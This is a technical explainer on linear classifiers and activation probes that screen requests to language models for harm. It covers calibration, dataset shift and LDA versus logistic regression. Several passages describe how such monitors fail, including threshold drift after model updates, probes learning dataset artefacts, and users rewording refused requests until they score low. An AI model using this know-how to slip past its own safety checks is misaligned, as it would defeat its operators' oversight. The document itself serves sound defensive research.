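# How linear classifiers over text embeddings detect harmful requests when the data change

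## Linear classifiers over embeddings and the ways requests change

Companies that offer language models to the public screen incoming requests for harmful ones, such as requests for help with fraud, stalking or malware. A linear classifier over embeddings is one of the least compute-intensive ways to do this. An embedding represents a text as a vector, a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and similar texts tend to get similar numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and flags the request if the total reaches a threshold. Developers fit the weights to past requests that people or other models have labelled harmful or benign. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the requests, the rules about what counts as harmful and sometimes the embeddings change.

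### From text to decision

A programmer asks: "How do I kill the process stuck on port 8080?" An embedding model turns the question into a vector *x* with, say, 384 coordinates, and the classifier computes a score:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₈₄*x*₃₈₄ + *b*

The *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. If the score is 1.0 and the operator has set the threshold at 0, the system flags the request. The programmer meant no harm, but if most past requests with "kill" in them were about violence, the weights will tend to raise the score of requests containing that word. The operator decides whether a flag leads to a refusal, an entry in a log, or a slower and better check.

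Two standard methods for finding the weights are logistic regression, which fits them directly to the labels, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA models each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points. Each cloud has its own centre, but both have the same covariance matrix (the same spread and tilt), and LDA calculates the weights from the centres and this shared matrix. With either method, the score estimates the log-odds that the request is harmful, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it is harmful and the probability that it is benign. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 1.0 means a 73% probability that the request is harmful.

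### Where the vectors come from

Some systems get their vectors from a separate text encoder, a model whose only job is to produce embeddings. Ayub and Majumdar (2024) used such encoders to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a language model. They knew of no earlier study of this kind when they wrote *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*. They pooled public datasets into 467,057 distinct prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and embedded each prompt with three encoders, whose vectors had 1,536, 1,024 and 384 coordinates. They trained classifiers on a random 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

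Logistic regression performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64. AUROC measures how reliably a classifier scores malicious prompts above benign ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can draw curved or jagged boundaries, reached 0.73 to 0.76. Ayub and Majumdar also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, saw no clear line between the classes, and concluded that linear methods suited the task less well. The plots are weak evidence for this, because two classes can overlap completely in two dimensions while a flat boundary separates them in 1,536. In the one projection where they measured it, the two dimensions carried about a quarter of the variation in the data. The AUROC figures are better evidence, at least for those encoders and that pool of prompts. Since the random split drew the test prompts from the same pool as the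 training prompts, the study did not measure how the classifiers perform when requests change.

Other systems classify vectors that the guarded language model already computes. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors are the model's hidden states, and a small classifier over them is called an activation probe. There are several ways to get one score from these many vectors. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, take the vector at the last token of the prompt, fit a Gaussian classifier with a shared covariance matrix at each layer, and combine the layers with learned weights. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several ways of pooling over tokens, using one layer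 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They chose an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and so is not strictly linear, though a plain average performed nearly as well.

Most of the recent evidence concerns hidden states. A linear classifier computes its score the same way on embeddings from a separate encoder, but a result measured on one kind of vector may not hold for the other.

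### Why operators use them, and what they give up

The main alternative is a guard model, a separate language model trained to judge whether a request or response is harmful. Running one on every request costs money and adds delay. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy, assuming the guarded model has already computed its hidden states. Chrabąszcz and colleagues estimate that their method adds less than 0.001% to the computation the model uses to process the prompt. An operator with a separate encoder still has to run the encoder. Small classifiers also need few labelled examples. The method of Chrabąszcz and colleagues became competitive with 1,000 labelled examples, and McKenzie and colleagues measurably improved their probes by adding 32 samples from the setting where the probes would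 be used.

How much accuracy this loses depends on the measure. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared methods by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Averaged over eight test sets, their method scored between 86.0 and 90.2 depending on the underlying language model, against 88.9 for the best of five guard models and 73.1 for the worst. McKenzie and colleagues used a stricter test, in which each monitor could flag only 1% of the low-stakes conversations, and measured the share of high-stakes ones it caught. The high-stakes category includes medical and financial advice as well as harmful requests. Their best probe caught 43%, and the best language-model monitor 55%. They judged that neither should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and recommended the probe as a first filter ahead of a check that takes more computation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026)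 point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that each false alarm in such an arrangement still triggers the slow check.

Linear classifiers are also harder to adapt to a new policy. OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the written policy as input along with the text, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. A linear classifier learns only from examples labelled under the policy, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. But OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, and that the guard model can be slow and expensive to run.

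### Measuring a classifier

The table holds ten invented requests with invented scores, four of them harmful. The last column converts each score into a probability.

| Request | Correct label | Score | Stated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text message posing as a bank to collect card numbers | harmful | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Draft threats to send to a former colleague | harmful | 2.0 | 0.88 |
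| Kill the process stuck on port 8080 | benign | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Work out a stranger's home address from her photos | harmful | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Explain how detectives in novels catch poisoners | benign | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Write reviews of my shop by twenty made-up customers | harmful | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Summarise a court ruling on fraud | benign | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Translate a rental contract | benign | −2.0 | 0.12 |
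| Plan a week of vegetarian meals | benign | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Convert 40 miles to kilometres | benign | −4.0 | 0.02 |

With the threshold at 0, the classifier flags the first four requests. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags, here one of six, or 17%. If the operator raises the threshold to 1.5, the false positive rate drops to zero and recall drops to 50%. In practice, operators often choose a tolerable false positive rate first, commonly 1%, and then set the threshold at the score that 1% of a sample of benign requests reach.

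AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one, so it does not depend on the threshold. In the table, the harmful request scores higher in 21 of the 24 harmful-benign pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among requests to which a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the disagreement. It sorts the requests into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual share of harmful requests, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

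ECE = Σ (requests in bin ÷ all requests) × |actual share − average stated probability|

With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin of the table has an average predicted probability of 0.80, and the actual share of harmful requests is 0.75. In the lower bin, both are about 0.17. The ECE is 0.02, which is good, but ten requests are far too few to show that the classifier is well calibrated.

If every score rises by 0.75, the order of the requests does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But the question about detective novels now crosses the threshold, which doubles the false positive rate to 33%, and the ECE rises to 0.12. An operator who knew the size of the shift could undo it by subtracting 0.75. Such corrections usually take the form corrected score = intercept + slope × score, and here the intercept is −0.75 and the slope is 1.

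Real systems show the same pattern. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze activation probes with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language models with updated versions. In the worst of 18 test cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the cases, so an operator who tracked only AUROC would have missed the increase.

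Guard models also have calibration problems. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, computed ECE for six guard models that classify prompts, using each model's confidence in the label it chose. Average ECE across seven test sets ranged from 14.4% for the best model to 28.5% for the worst, and anything above 10% is usually considered poor. The models tended to be overconfident. Several gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%, far higher than their accuracy justified.

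### Four kinds of change

Write X for a request and Y for its correct label. The standard vocabulary distinguishes changes by which probabilities move and which stay fixed.

Suppose a service drops its sign-up requirement and the share of harmful requests, P(Y = harmful), rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, while the mix of requests within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. This is prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift.

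In covariate shift, the distribution of requests, P(X), changes while the correct label for any given request, P(Y | X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In request screening, it could happen when a company launches a programming assistant and starts receiving many questions about killing processes. These questions are still benign, but the training data contained few of them. A new harm topic can also be covariate shift. For example, fraudsters might invent a scam that the policy already forbids but that doesn't appear in the training data.

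The mix of topics can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on its consumer site between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% and coding continued to move to the interface that developers build on. Winter holidays explain part of the drop in coursework, so some of the change may reverse every year. These topic shares don't measure how much a classifier's scores would have changed.

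Real changes in requests rarely fit one definition. The programming assistant brings new kinds of benign requests and, by adding so many of them, also lowers the harmful share. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this mixed covariate shift, to distinguish it from pure covariate shift, in which P(Y) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift, so an operator has to know or assume how the change came about.

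Concept shift is a change in which requests count as harmful. For example, Anthropic announced a new section of its usage policy on malicious attacks on computers and networks. It also replaced blanket restrictions on lobbying and campaign content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin. C# Corner's *Usage Policy Update* says the changes took effect on September 15, 2025. A request to draft an honest campaign leaflet could therefore go from forbidden to allowed even though its wording stayed the same. A classifier fitted under the old policy would still give it the old score. OpenAI, in a post that HackerNoon quotes, says that a policy change requires retraining a traditional classifier. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how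 labels relate to inputs.

Authors define concept shift differently, though. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) also uses the term for cases where P(Y) is constant and P(X | Y) changes, which could include a new harm topic. The narrower sense is more useful to an operator because a new topic requires more examples, while a new policy makes some old labels wrong.

An embedding-model change alters the vectors but not the requests or the policy. When the operator upgrades the encoder, the question about port 8080 gets a different vector, and the old weights multiply coordinates that mean something else. The software fails at once if the new vectors have a different number of coordinates, and somebody fixes it, but if the number is the same, the classifier keeps producing plausible scores. For an activation probe, any update to the guarded model's weights is a change of this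 kind, and the people who maintain the probe may not control when it happens.

Users also change their requests on purpose. Someone whose request is refused may reword it and try again, and the versions that get through are the ones that score low. This is covariate shift, since the reworded request is as harmful as the first, but the shift is in the direction that reduces the classifier's performance most. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on deliberately altered harmful prompts. One model classified them well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%.

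### Kinds of evidence

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, and the mean of one class moves by a known amount, the new false positive rate can be calculated exactly. Whether real embeddings are close enough to Gaussian for this calculation to be accurate has to be measured.

Controlled experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Some use artificial data. In an experiment by Varshney that Shire and Kim describe, shifting constructed scores by a constant lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold but did not change AUROC. In their own work, Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and swapped in published model updates, so the size of the change was realistic. Such experiments can establish a cause, but they can't show how often it operates in practice or which other causes operate with it.

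Tests on unseen datasets come closer to ordinary use. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and obtained a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets from other sources. In such tests the topics, writing style and labelling rules all differ at once, so a drop in performance is hard to explain. A probe can also keep ranking texts well when its threshold no longer works. The hidden-state probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) kept a similar AUROC on successor models, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. A high score can also be an artefact of the dataset. Kale and Vishwanath reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation for prompt-injection probes without a language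 model, using only the lengths of the texts and their position in the conversation.

Researchers can simulate a request stream by replaying labelled requests in sequence and introducing a change at a chosen point. They can count how many requests pass after the change before a detector raises an alarm, and how often it raises a false alarm. The results depend on the schedule of changes the researchers chose.

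Production reports describe real traffic and the mixture of changes in it, but they are the hardest to check, because companies choose which figures to publish and operators rarely label the requests that a classifier let through. Without those labels, operators can estimate false alarms far better than missed harmful requests.

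## The Gaussian model behind linear discriminant analysis

The LDA weights follow algebraically from the class means and the shared covariance matrix. The derivation also shows which of LDA's results depend on which assumption, and a wrong assumption affects some results much less than others.

### From Bayes' rule to a weighted sum

Let *m*₀ be the average embedding of benign requests and *m*₁ the average embedding of harmful ones. Let π₁ be the share of requests that are harmful and π₀ the share that are benign. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request with embedding *x* is harmful are

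P(harmful | *x*) ÷ P(benign | *x*) = (π₁ ÷ π₀) × (*p*₁(*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*x*))

Here *p*₁(*x*) is the density of the harmful class at *x*, which measures how often harmful requests land near that point, and *p*₀(*x*) is the density of the benign class. LDA assumes that both densities are Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean *m* and covariance matrix *S* is

log *p*(*x*) = −½ (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*) − ½ log det *S* + constant

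The matrix *S* has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates everywhere else. *S*⁻¹ is its inverse, and its determinant, det *S*, grows with the volume of the cloud. The ᵀ turns a column into a row so that the product is a single number. The expression (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the request to the class mean. Mahalanobis distance is measured relative to the spread of the data, so a distance of 2 in a direction with standard deviation 2 counts the same as a distance of 1 in a direction with standard deviation 1.

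Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

*x*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*x* − 2*m*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*x* + *m*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*m*

The term *x*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*x* is quadratic in *x* and does not contain the mean. If the two classes have the same *S*, it is identical for both, and so is the determinant, and both cancel when one log density is subtracted from the other. The log-odds are then a weighted sum plus a constant:

*s*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*

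*w* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

*b* = −½ (*m*₁ + *m*₀)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + log(π₁ ÷ π₀)

The inverse matrix in *w* matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose there are two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and harmful requests average one unit higher on the first coordinate and the same on the second. The weights are then 2.78 and −2.22. The second coordinate carries no information about harm by itself, but it shares much of the first's noise, so subtracting it removes some of that noise. With equal numbers in each class, the error rate is 20%. *Naive Bayes*, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class, uses only the first coordinate here and has an error rate of 31%. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that naive Bayes matches LDA only when the difference between the means is an eigenvector of *S*, that is, when it lies along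 one of the axes of the cloud.

The term log(π₁ ÷ π₀) in the intercept is the log prior odds. It is zero if half the training requests are harmful. If 1 request in 200 is harmful in actual use, it should be −5.3, and if the operator leaves it at zero, the classifier's probabilities of harm will be far too high.

### When the two classes have different spreads

If the covariance matrices differ, nothing cancels, and the log-odds are

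*s*(*x*) = −½ *x*ᵀ(*S*₁⁻¹ − *S*₀⁻¹)*x* + (*S*₁⁻¹*m*₁ − *S*₀⁻¹*m*₀)ᵀ*x* + *c*

*c* = −½ *m*₁ᵀ*S*₁⁻¹*m*₁ + ½ *m*₀ᵀ*S*₀⁻¹*m*₀ − ½ log(det *S*₁ ÷ det *S*₀) + log(π₁ ÷ π₀)

This is the score of quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), and its boundary is curved.

In an invented example with a single coordinate, benign requests have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful requests have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the classes are equally common. If an operator uses LDA anyway, it replaces the two variances, 1 and 4, with their average, 2.5. Its weight is 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, its intercept is −1.8, and it flags every request above 1.5. The correct score, which QDA would find with enough data, is 0.375*x*² + 0.75*x* − 1.82. QDA flags requests above 1.42 and also those below −3.42.

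LDA misclassifies 14.7% of requests and QDA 14.6%. No operator would pay for the second method on the strength of that difference. The probabilities are another matter:

| Position of the request | Probability of harm from LDA | True probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.1% | 77% |
| −2 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 54% |
| 3 | 86% | 98% |

The benign cloud lies between the harmful cloud and a request at −4, so LDA gives that request a very low score. But the harmful cloud is wide enough to reach past the benign cloud on both sides. Measured in each cloud's own standard deviations, the request is 4 from the benign mean and 3.5 from the harmful mean.

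The error rate barely reflects this because very few requests fall that far out. About 1 in 2,000 falls below −3.42, so a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none. If users start sending a new kind of request that lands at −4, LDA will let nearly all of these requests through with high confidence. The gap at 3 is easier to find because a quarter of all requests lie above that point, and an ordinary calibration check covers them.

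With more coordinates, the difference in spread can matter on ordinary requests too. In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, Lee and Wang analyse two Gaussian classes in which one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other. For ten coordinates, with means two standard deviations apart and one class having twice the standard deviation of the other in every direction, their formulas give an error rate of about 5% for QDA and 23% for the best possible flat boundary. Points from the wider class tend to lie further from the centre, so each coordinate adds a little evidence about which class a request belongs to, but a weighted sum of the coordinates cannot use that evidence. The near tie in the one-coordinate example therefore does not show how the methods would compare on embeddings with hundreds of coordinates. That depends on how much the spreads of the real classes differ,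 which has to be measured.

### Direction, threshold and probabilities

The Gaussian model with a shared covariance matrix gives a direction (the weights up to a common scale), a threshold and probabilities. An operator may need only some of these.

The direction needs the weakest assumptions. The statistician Ronald Fisher derived it without a model of the classes, by looking for the direction *v* that maximises

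*J*(*v*) = (*v*ᵀ*m*₁ − *v*ᵀ*m*₀)² ÷ *v*ᵀ*S**v*

The numerator is the squared distance between the class means after projecting every request onto *v*, and the denominator is the average variance within the classes along *v*. The ratio is largest at *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀), the same weights as before. The formula uses only means and covariances, so the classes can have any distribution for which these exist. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, Fisher's criterion and the probability model give the same boundaries. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov, 2026) confirmed this on synthetic data.

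Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use LDA only to compute a harm direction at each layer of a language model. They project the hidden state of the prompt's last token onto each direction and pass a summary of these projections to a small neural network. The network makes the decision, so they don't use LDA's own threshold or probabilities.

However, maximising Fisher's ratio does not always minimise errors. Lee and Wang show that if one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other, the best flat boundary still has LDA's direction and only the intercept changes. In the one-coordinate example, the best single threshold is 1.42 instead of 1.5, which lowers the error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the matrices also differ in shape, so that the clouds stretch in different directions, the best direction usually changes too.

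An operator can also set the threshold from the scores of a sample of benign requests instead of from the model. Suppose the operator in the example wants to flag 1% of benign requests. LDA estimates their variance as 2.5, which puts the threshold at 3.68. Their true variance is 1, so this threshold flags only about 0.01% of them and catches 37% of harmful requests. A threshold set from the sample is 2.33 and catches 63% of harmful requests, with the same direction. This method requires the sampled requests to resemble future ones, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the classes.

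Correct probabilities require the strongest condition, which is that the log-odds are linear in *x* wherever requests occur. Adjusting the slope and intercept afterwards can correct probabilities that are too extreme or too high throughout, but the log-odds stay linear. In the example, the true probability of harm is lowest at *x* = −1 and rises as *x* decreases further. LDA's probability keeps falling, so it ranks requests below −1 in reverse order. These make up 16% of benign requests and 2% of harmful ones.

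### Classes that are not Gaussian

Fraud, stalking and malware requests have different vocabularies, so an encoder will tend to place them in different regions. A mixture with one Gaussian per topic therefore fits harmful requests more closely than a single Gaussian. The class mean is then the average of the topic centres, weighted by how common each topic is, and the class covariance includes the spread between those centres.

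In an invented example with two coordinates, benign requests centre on (0, 0), fraud on (4, 0) and stalking on (0, 4), all with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Half the training requests are benign. If fraud and stalking are equally common among the harmful half, LDA weights the two coordinates equally, catches 92% of requests on each topic and flags 8% of benign requests. If 95% of harmful requests are about fraud, the weights become 3.02 and 0.98, and LDA catches 98% of fraud requests but only 27% of stalking requests, while flagging 3% of benign ones. Overall recall rises from 92% to 94%, so it doesn't reveal that the classifier misses most stalking requests. Overall recall would fall noticeably if stalking requests became more common.

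Data can also depart from the Gaussian model by having heavy tails, meaning that extreme points turn up much more often than a Gaussian predicts. Suppose both classes follow Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, with centres at 0 and 3 and equal spread. By symmetry, the threshold of 1.5 is still correct. At *x* = 10, however, LDA gives a 99.98% probability of harm, when the true value is 80%. A point that far out is unlikely under either class, so it is only moderate evidence for one over the other, but LDA's log-odds grow in proportion to the distance, without limit. This is the milder of the two failures because it affects only the confidence, not the decision.

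Many text encoders also scale every embedding to length 1, which puts all requests on the surface of a sphere, where no Gaussian distribution can fit exactly. The scaling also makes the variances of all coordinates within a class add up to 1 minus the squared length of the class mean. A class that covers many topics has a short mean, because its topics partly cancel when averaged, so its total variance is larger than that of a narrow class. Two classes can have equal covariance matrices only if their means have the same length.

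Even so, a linear score can be exactly right on a sphere. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, restate a condition that is much weaker than Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix. The log-odds are linear if each class has a density of the form

*p*(*x*) = exp(θᵀ*x*) × *A* × *h*(*x*)

where the vector θ and the constant *A* may differ between classes, while *h*, which can have almost any shape, is the same for both. The von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round Gaussian cloud, fits this form. The log-odds between two such classes are linear even when one gathers much more tightly around its centre than the other. LDA will not in general find the correct weights in that case, because it derives them from a pooled covariance matrix. Logistic regression will, given enough data.

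Developers could try to train the encoder so that its embeddings fit the Gaussian model. Bolatov and colleagues did this with synthetic data in three classes, adjusting the encoder, the class means and the shared covariance matrix together to maximise the likelihood. The encoder mapped two of the classes to the same place, and test accuracy was 66.6%. The likelihood increases as each class's cloud of embeddings tightens, and it includes no penalty for two clouds coinciding. When they fixed the means at equal distances from one another and made the clouds round, accuracy rose to 99.4%. An operator who uses an off-the-shelf encoder cannot shape the embeddings in this way.

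### LDA against logistic regression

Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable given the embeddings. It assumes nothing about how the embeddings are distributed, so their distribution provides no information about the weights.

In 1975, the statistician Bradley Efron calculated how many more examples logistic regression needs than linear discriminant analysis when the classes really are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix. Both methods approach the best possible error rate as the training set grows, and the excess over that rate shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. Relative efficiency compares the two excesses, and a value of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do equally well. The efficiencies below are Efron's, as Lee and Wang reproduce them for classes of equal size.

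| Mahalanobis distance between the means | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples it needs for every 100 that LDA needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 101 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 111 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 156 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 292 |

LDA gains most when the classes are far apart, because few requests then lie near the boundary. Logistic regression learns mainly from those few, whereas LDA uses every request to estimate the means and the covariance. Class imbalance, which is normal in request screening, can increase LDA's advantage. At a distance of 3, the efficiency of logistic regression relative to LDA falls from 0.641 to 0.511 when one class makes up 90% of the data and there are many coordinates. These figures are limits for a fixed number of coordinates and a growing training set, but Lee and Wang found the same ranking of the methods in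 simulations with five coordinates and 50 to 1,000 examples.

In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) argued that logistic regression has a final error rate at least as low as that of its generative counterpart (a method that, like LDA, models the distribution of each class), but that the generative method may get close to its own final rate with much less training data. This doesn't contradict Efron's result, because he assumed that the model is correct, in which case both methods have the same final error rate. Ng and Jordan allowed the model to be wrong, which can leave a generative classifier with errors that no amount of data removes.

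Ng and Jordan's best-known result does not extend to LDA with a full covariance matrix. They showed that, with *n* coordinates, a generative method can need on the order of log *n* examples, where logistic regression needs on the order of *n*. The generative method in their proof is naive Bayes, which estimates one variance per coordinate and ignores correlations, so it has far less to estimate than full-covariance LDA. The proof also needs further conditions, which hold, for instance, when a fixed fraction of the coordinates carries information about the class and the coordinates are independent within each class. For logistic regression, they analysed a version that directly minimises the number of training errors, which *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) calls impractical.

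Xue and Titterington reran the comparison with full-covariance LDA included. On eight real datasets with up to 60 numerical features, LDA beat logistic regression with small training sets and roughly matched it with large ones, even though statistical tests rejected normality for 234 of the 235 features and equal variances for 147. A failed normality test is therefore weak evidence that LDA will classify badly. In simulations with two coordinates, LDA did best when its assumptions held, and logistic regression generally did better when they did not, particularly with larger training sets. The difference was clearest for log-normal classes, which are both lopsided and heavy-tailed. Xue and Titterington concluded that no general rule settles the choice, which depends on how much one trusts the model of the embeddings compared with the model of the labels.

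A flat boundary can almost always separate a thousand examples perfectly in 4,096 dimensions. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights then has no finite solution, because the fit keeps improving as the weights grow and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. The direction of the weights still converges, giving the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes in its comparison with LDA. That boundary depends on the few examples closest to it. In practice, developers add a penalty and have to choose its strength.

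### Estimating the covariance matrix from too few examples

A covariance matrix for *d* coordinates has *d*(*d* + 1) ÷ 2 distinct entries, which is 73,920 for an encoder with 384 coordinates and about 8.4 million for a hidden state with 4,096. QDA estimates two such matrices, one for each class, and usually has fewer examples for the harmful class.

If the number of examples minus two is smaller than *d*, the pooled estimate has no inverse. The training data do not vary in some directions, so the estimated variance in those directions is zero, and the formula for *w* divides by that variance.

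Even with more examples than coordinates, sample estimates exaggerate the largest variances and understate the smallest. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as coordinates, the estimated variances in a large matrix range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix turns 0.09 into a factor of almost 12, when the correct factor is 1. The weights end up largest in the directions where the data happened to vary least.

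The consequences are large at realistic sizes. Suppose the embeddings have 384 coordinates, the training data contain 500 benign and 500 harmful examples, and the classes satisfy LDA's assumptions perfectly, with a Mahalanobis distance of 2 between their means. The lowest possible error rate is then 15.9%. The squared distance estimated from the training data averages about 9 instead of 4, which corresponds to an error rate of 6.7%. The standard approximation for large matrices puts the fitted classifier's actual error rate at about 25%. The classifier therefore makes many more errors than the best possible one, and its probabilities are far too confident, even though the Gaussian model holds and the requests have not changed.

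Ledoit and Wolf (2004) proposed what is now a common repair in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. They replace the sample matrix *S* by a weighted average of itself and a much simpler matrix:

*S** = (1 − α)*S* + α*v̄I*

Here *v̄* is the average variance over all coordinates, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This shrinkage moves every estimated variance towards the average, so the very small ones that caused the problem become larger. It also gives *S** an inverse even when *S* has none. With α = 0.2, the variance of 0.09 in the example above becomes 0.27, and the factor of 12 falls to less than 4.

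Ledoit and Wolf also give a formula for α, so developers don't need to tune it. The formula divides an estimate of the sampling error in *S* by the squared distance between *S* and the simple matrix. α moves towards 1 when examples are scarce, because the sampling error is large, and approaches 0 when they are plentiful, which gives ordinary LDA. In the example, the simple matrix equals the true covariance matrix, so the formula would give an α close to 1. The method does not require Gaussian data.

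At α = 1 the weights are proportional to *m*₁ − *m*₀, the difference between the class means, and do not depend on correlations. Shrinkage therefore makes LDA more stable but less able to cancel shared noise. Lee and Wang simulated this tradeoff with 100 examples, 100 coordinates and a lowest possible error rate of 15.9%, mixing the sample matrix with its own diagonal instead of with the identity. When the coordinates were uncorrelated, the diagonal alone and the mixture both added about 8.5 percentage points to the error rate. At a correlation of 0.5, the diagonal alone added 24.5 points and the mixture 9.6. Logistic regression with a penalty added 15.7 points without correlation and 13.4 with it. Lee and Wang chose the penalties and mixing weights that gave the lowest prediction error on each sample, which makes the methods that use them look better than they are.

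Ledoit and Wolf's formula chooses the α that minimises the expected error in the covariance matrix, which may not be the α that classifies requests best. It still prevents the worst failures, since Mohammad and Bayazıt report that their harmful-prompt detector lost up to 27 points of F1 without shrinkage when training data were scarce. Shrinkage does not correct a shared matrix that is wrong for both classes. In the one-coordinate example, the pooled variance would stay at 2.5, and the request at −4 would still get a probability of 0.1%.

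## What each kind of change does to a fixed linear score

If a class's embeddings are Gaussian, its scores are too, because each score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. With the weights *w* and the constant *b* fixed, a class with mean *m* and covariance matrix *S* has scores with mean *w*ᵀ*m* + *b* and variance *w*ᵀ*Sw*. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses these formulas. As long as both classes stay Gaussian, a change in the requests can affect the classifier only through five numbers: the mean and variance of each class's scores, and the share of requests that are harmful.

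### Two bell curves

Let μ₀ and σ₀² be the mean and variance of benign scores, and μ₁ and σ₁² those of harmful scores. Pick one request at random from each class. The harmful score minus the benign score is Gaussian too, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₀² + σ₁². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so, as *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves in a few lines,

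AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below *z*.

If both classes have the same variance σ², the quadratic terms cancel as they did for LDA, and the correct log-odds are a straight line in the score:

correct log-odds = log(π₁ ÷ π₀) + ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ²) × (*s* − (μ₀ + μ₁) ÷ 2)

The factor (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ² is the correct recalibration slope. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (Van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) derives the same slope for systems that judge whether two recordings come from the same person. When the gap between the class means equals the variance, the slope is 1 and the score needs no stretching or compressing. LDA scores meet this condition when the Gaussian model is correct, because both quantities equal the squared Mahalanobis distance between the classes.

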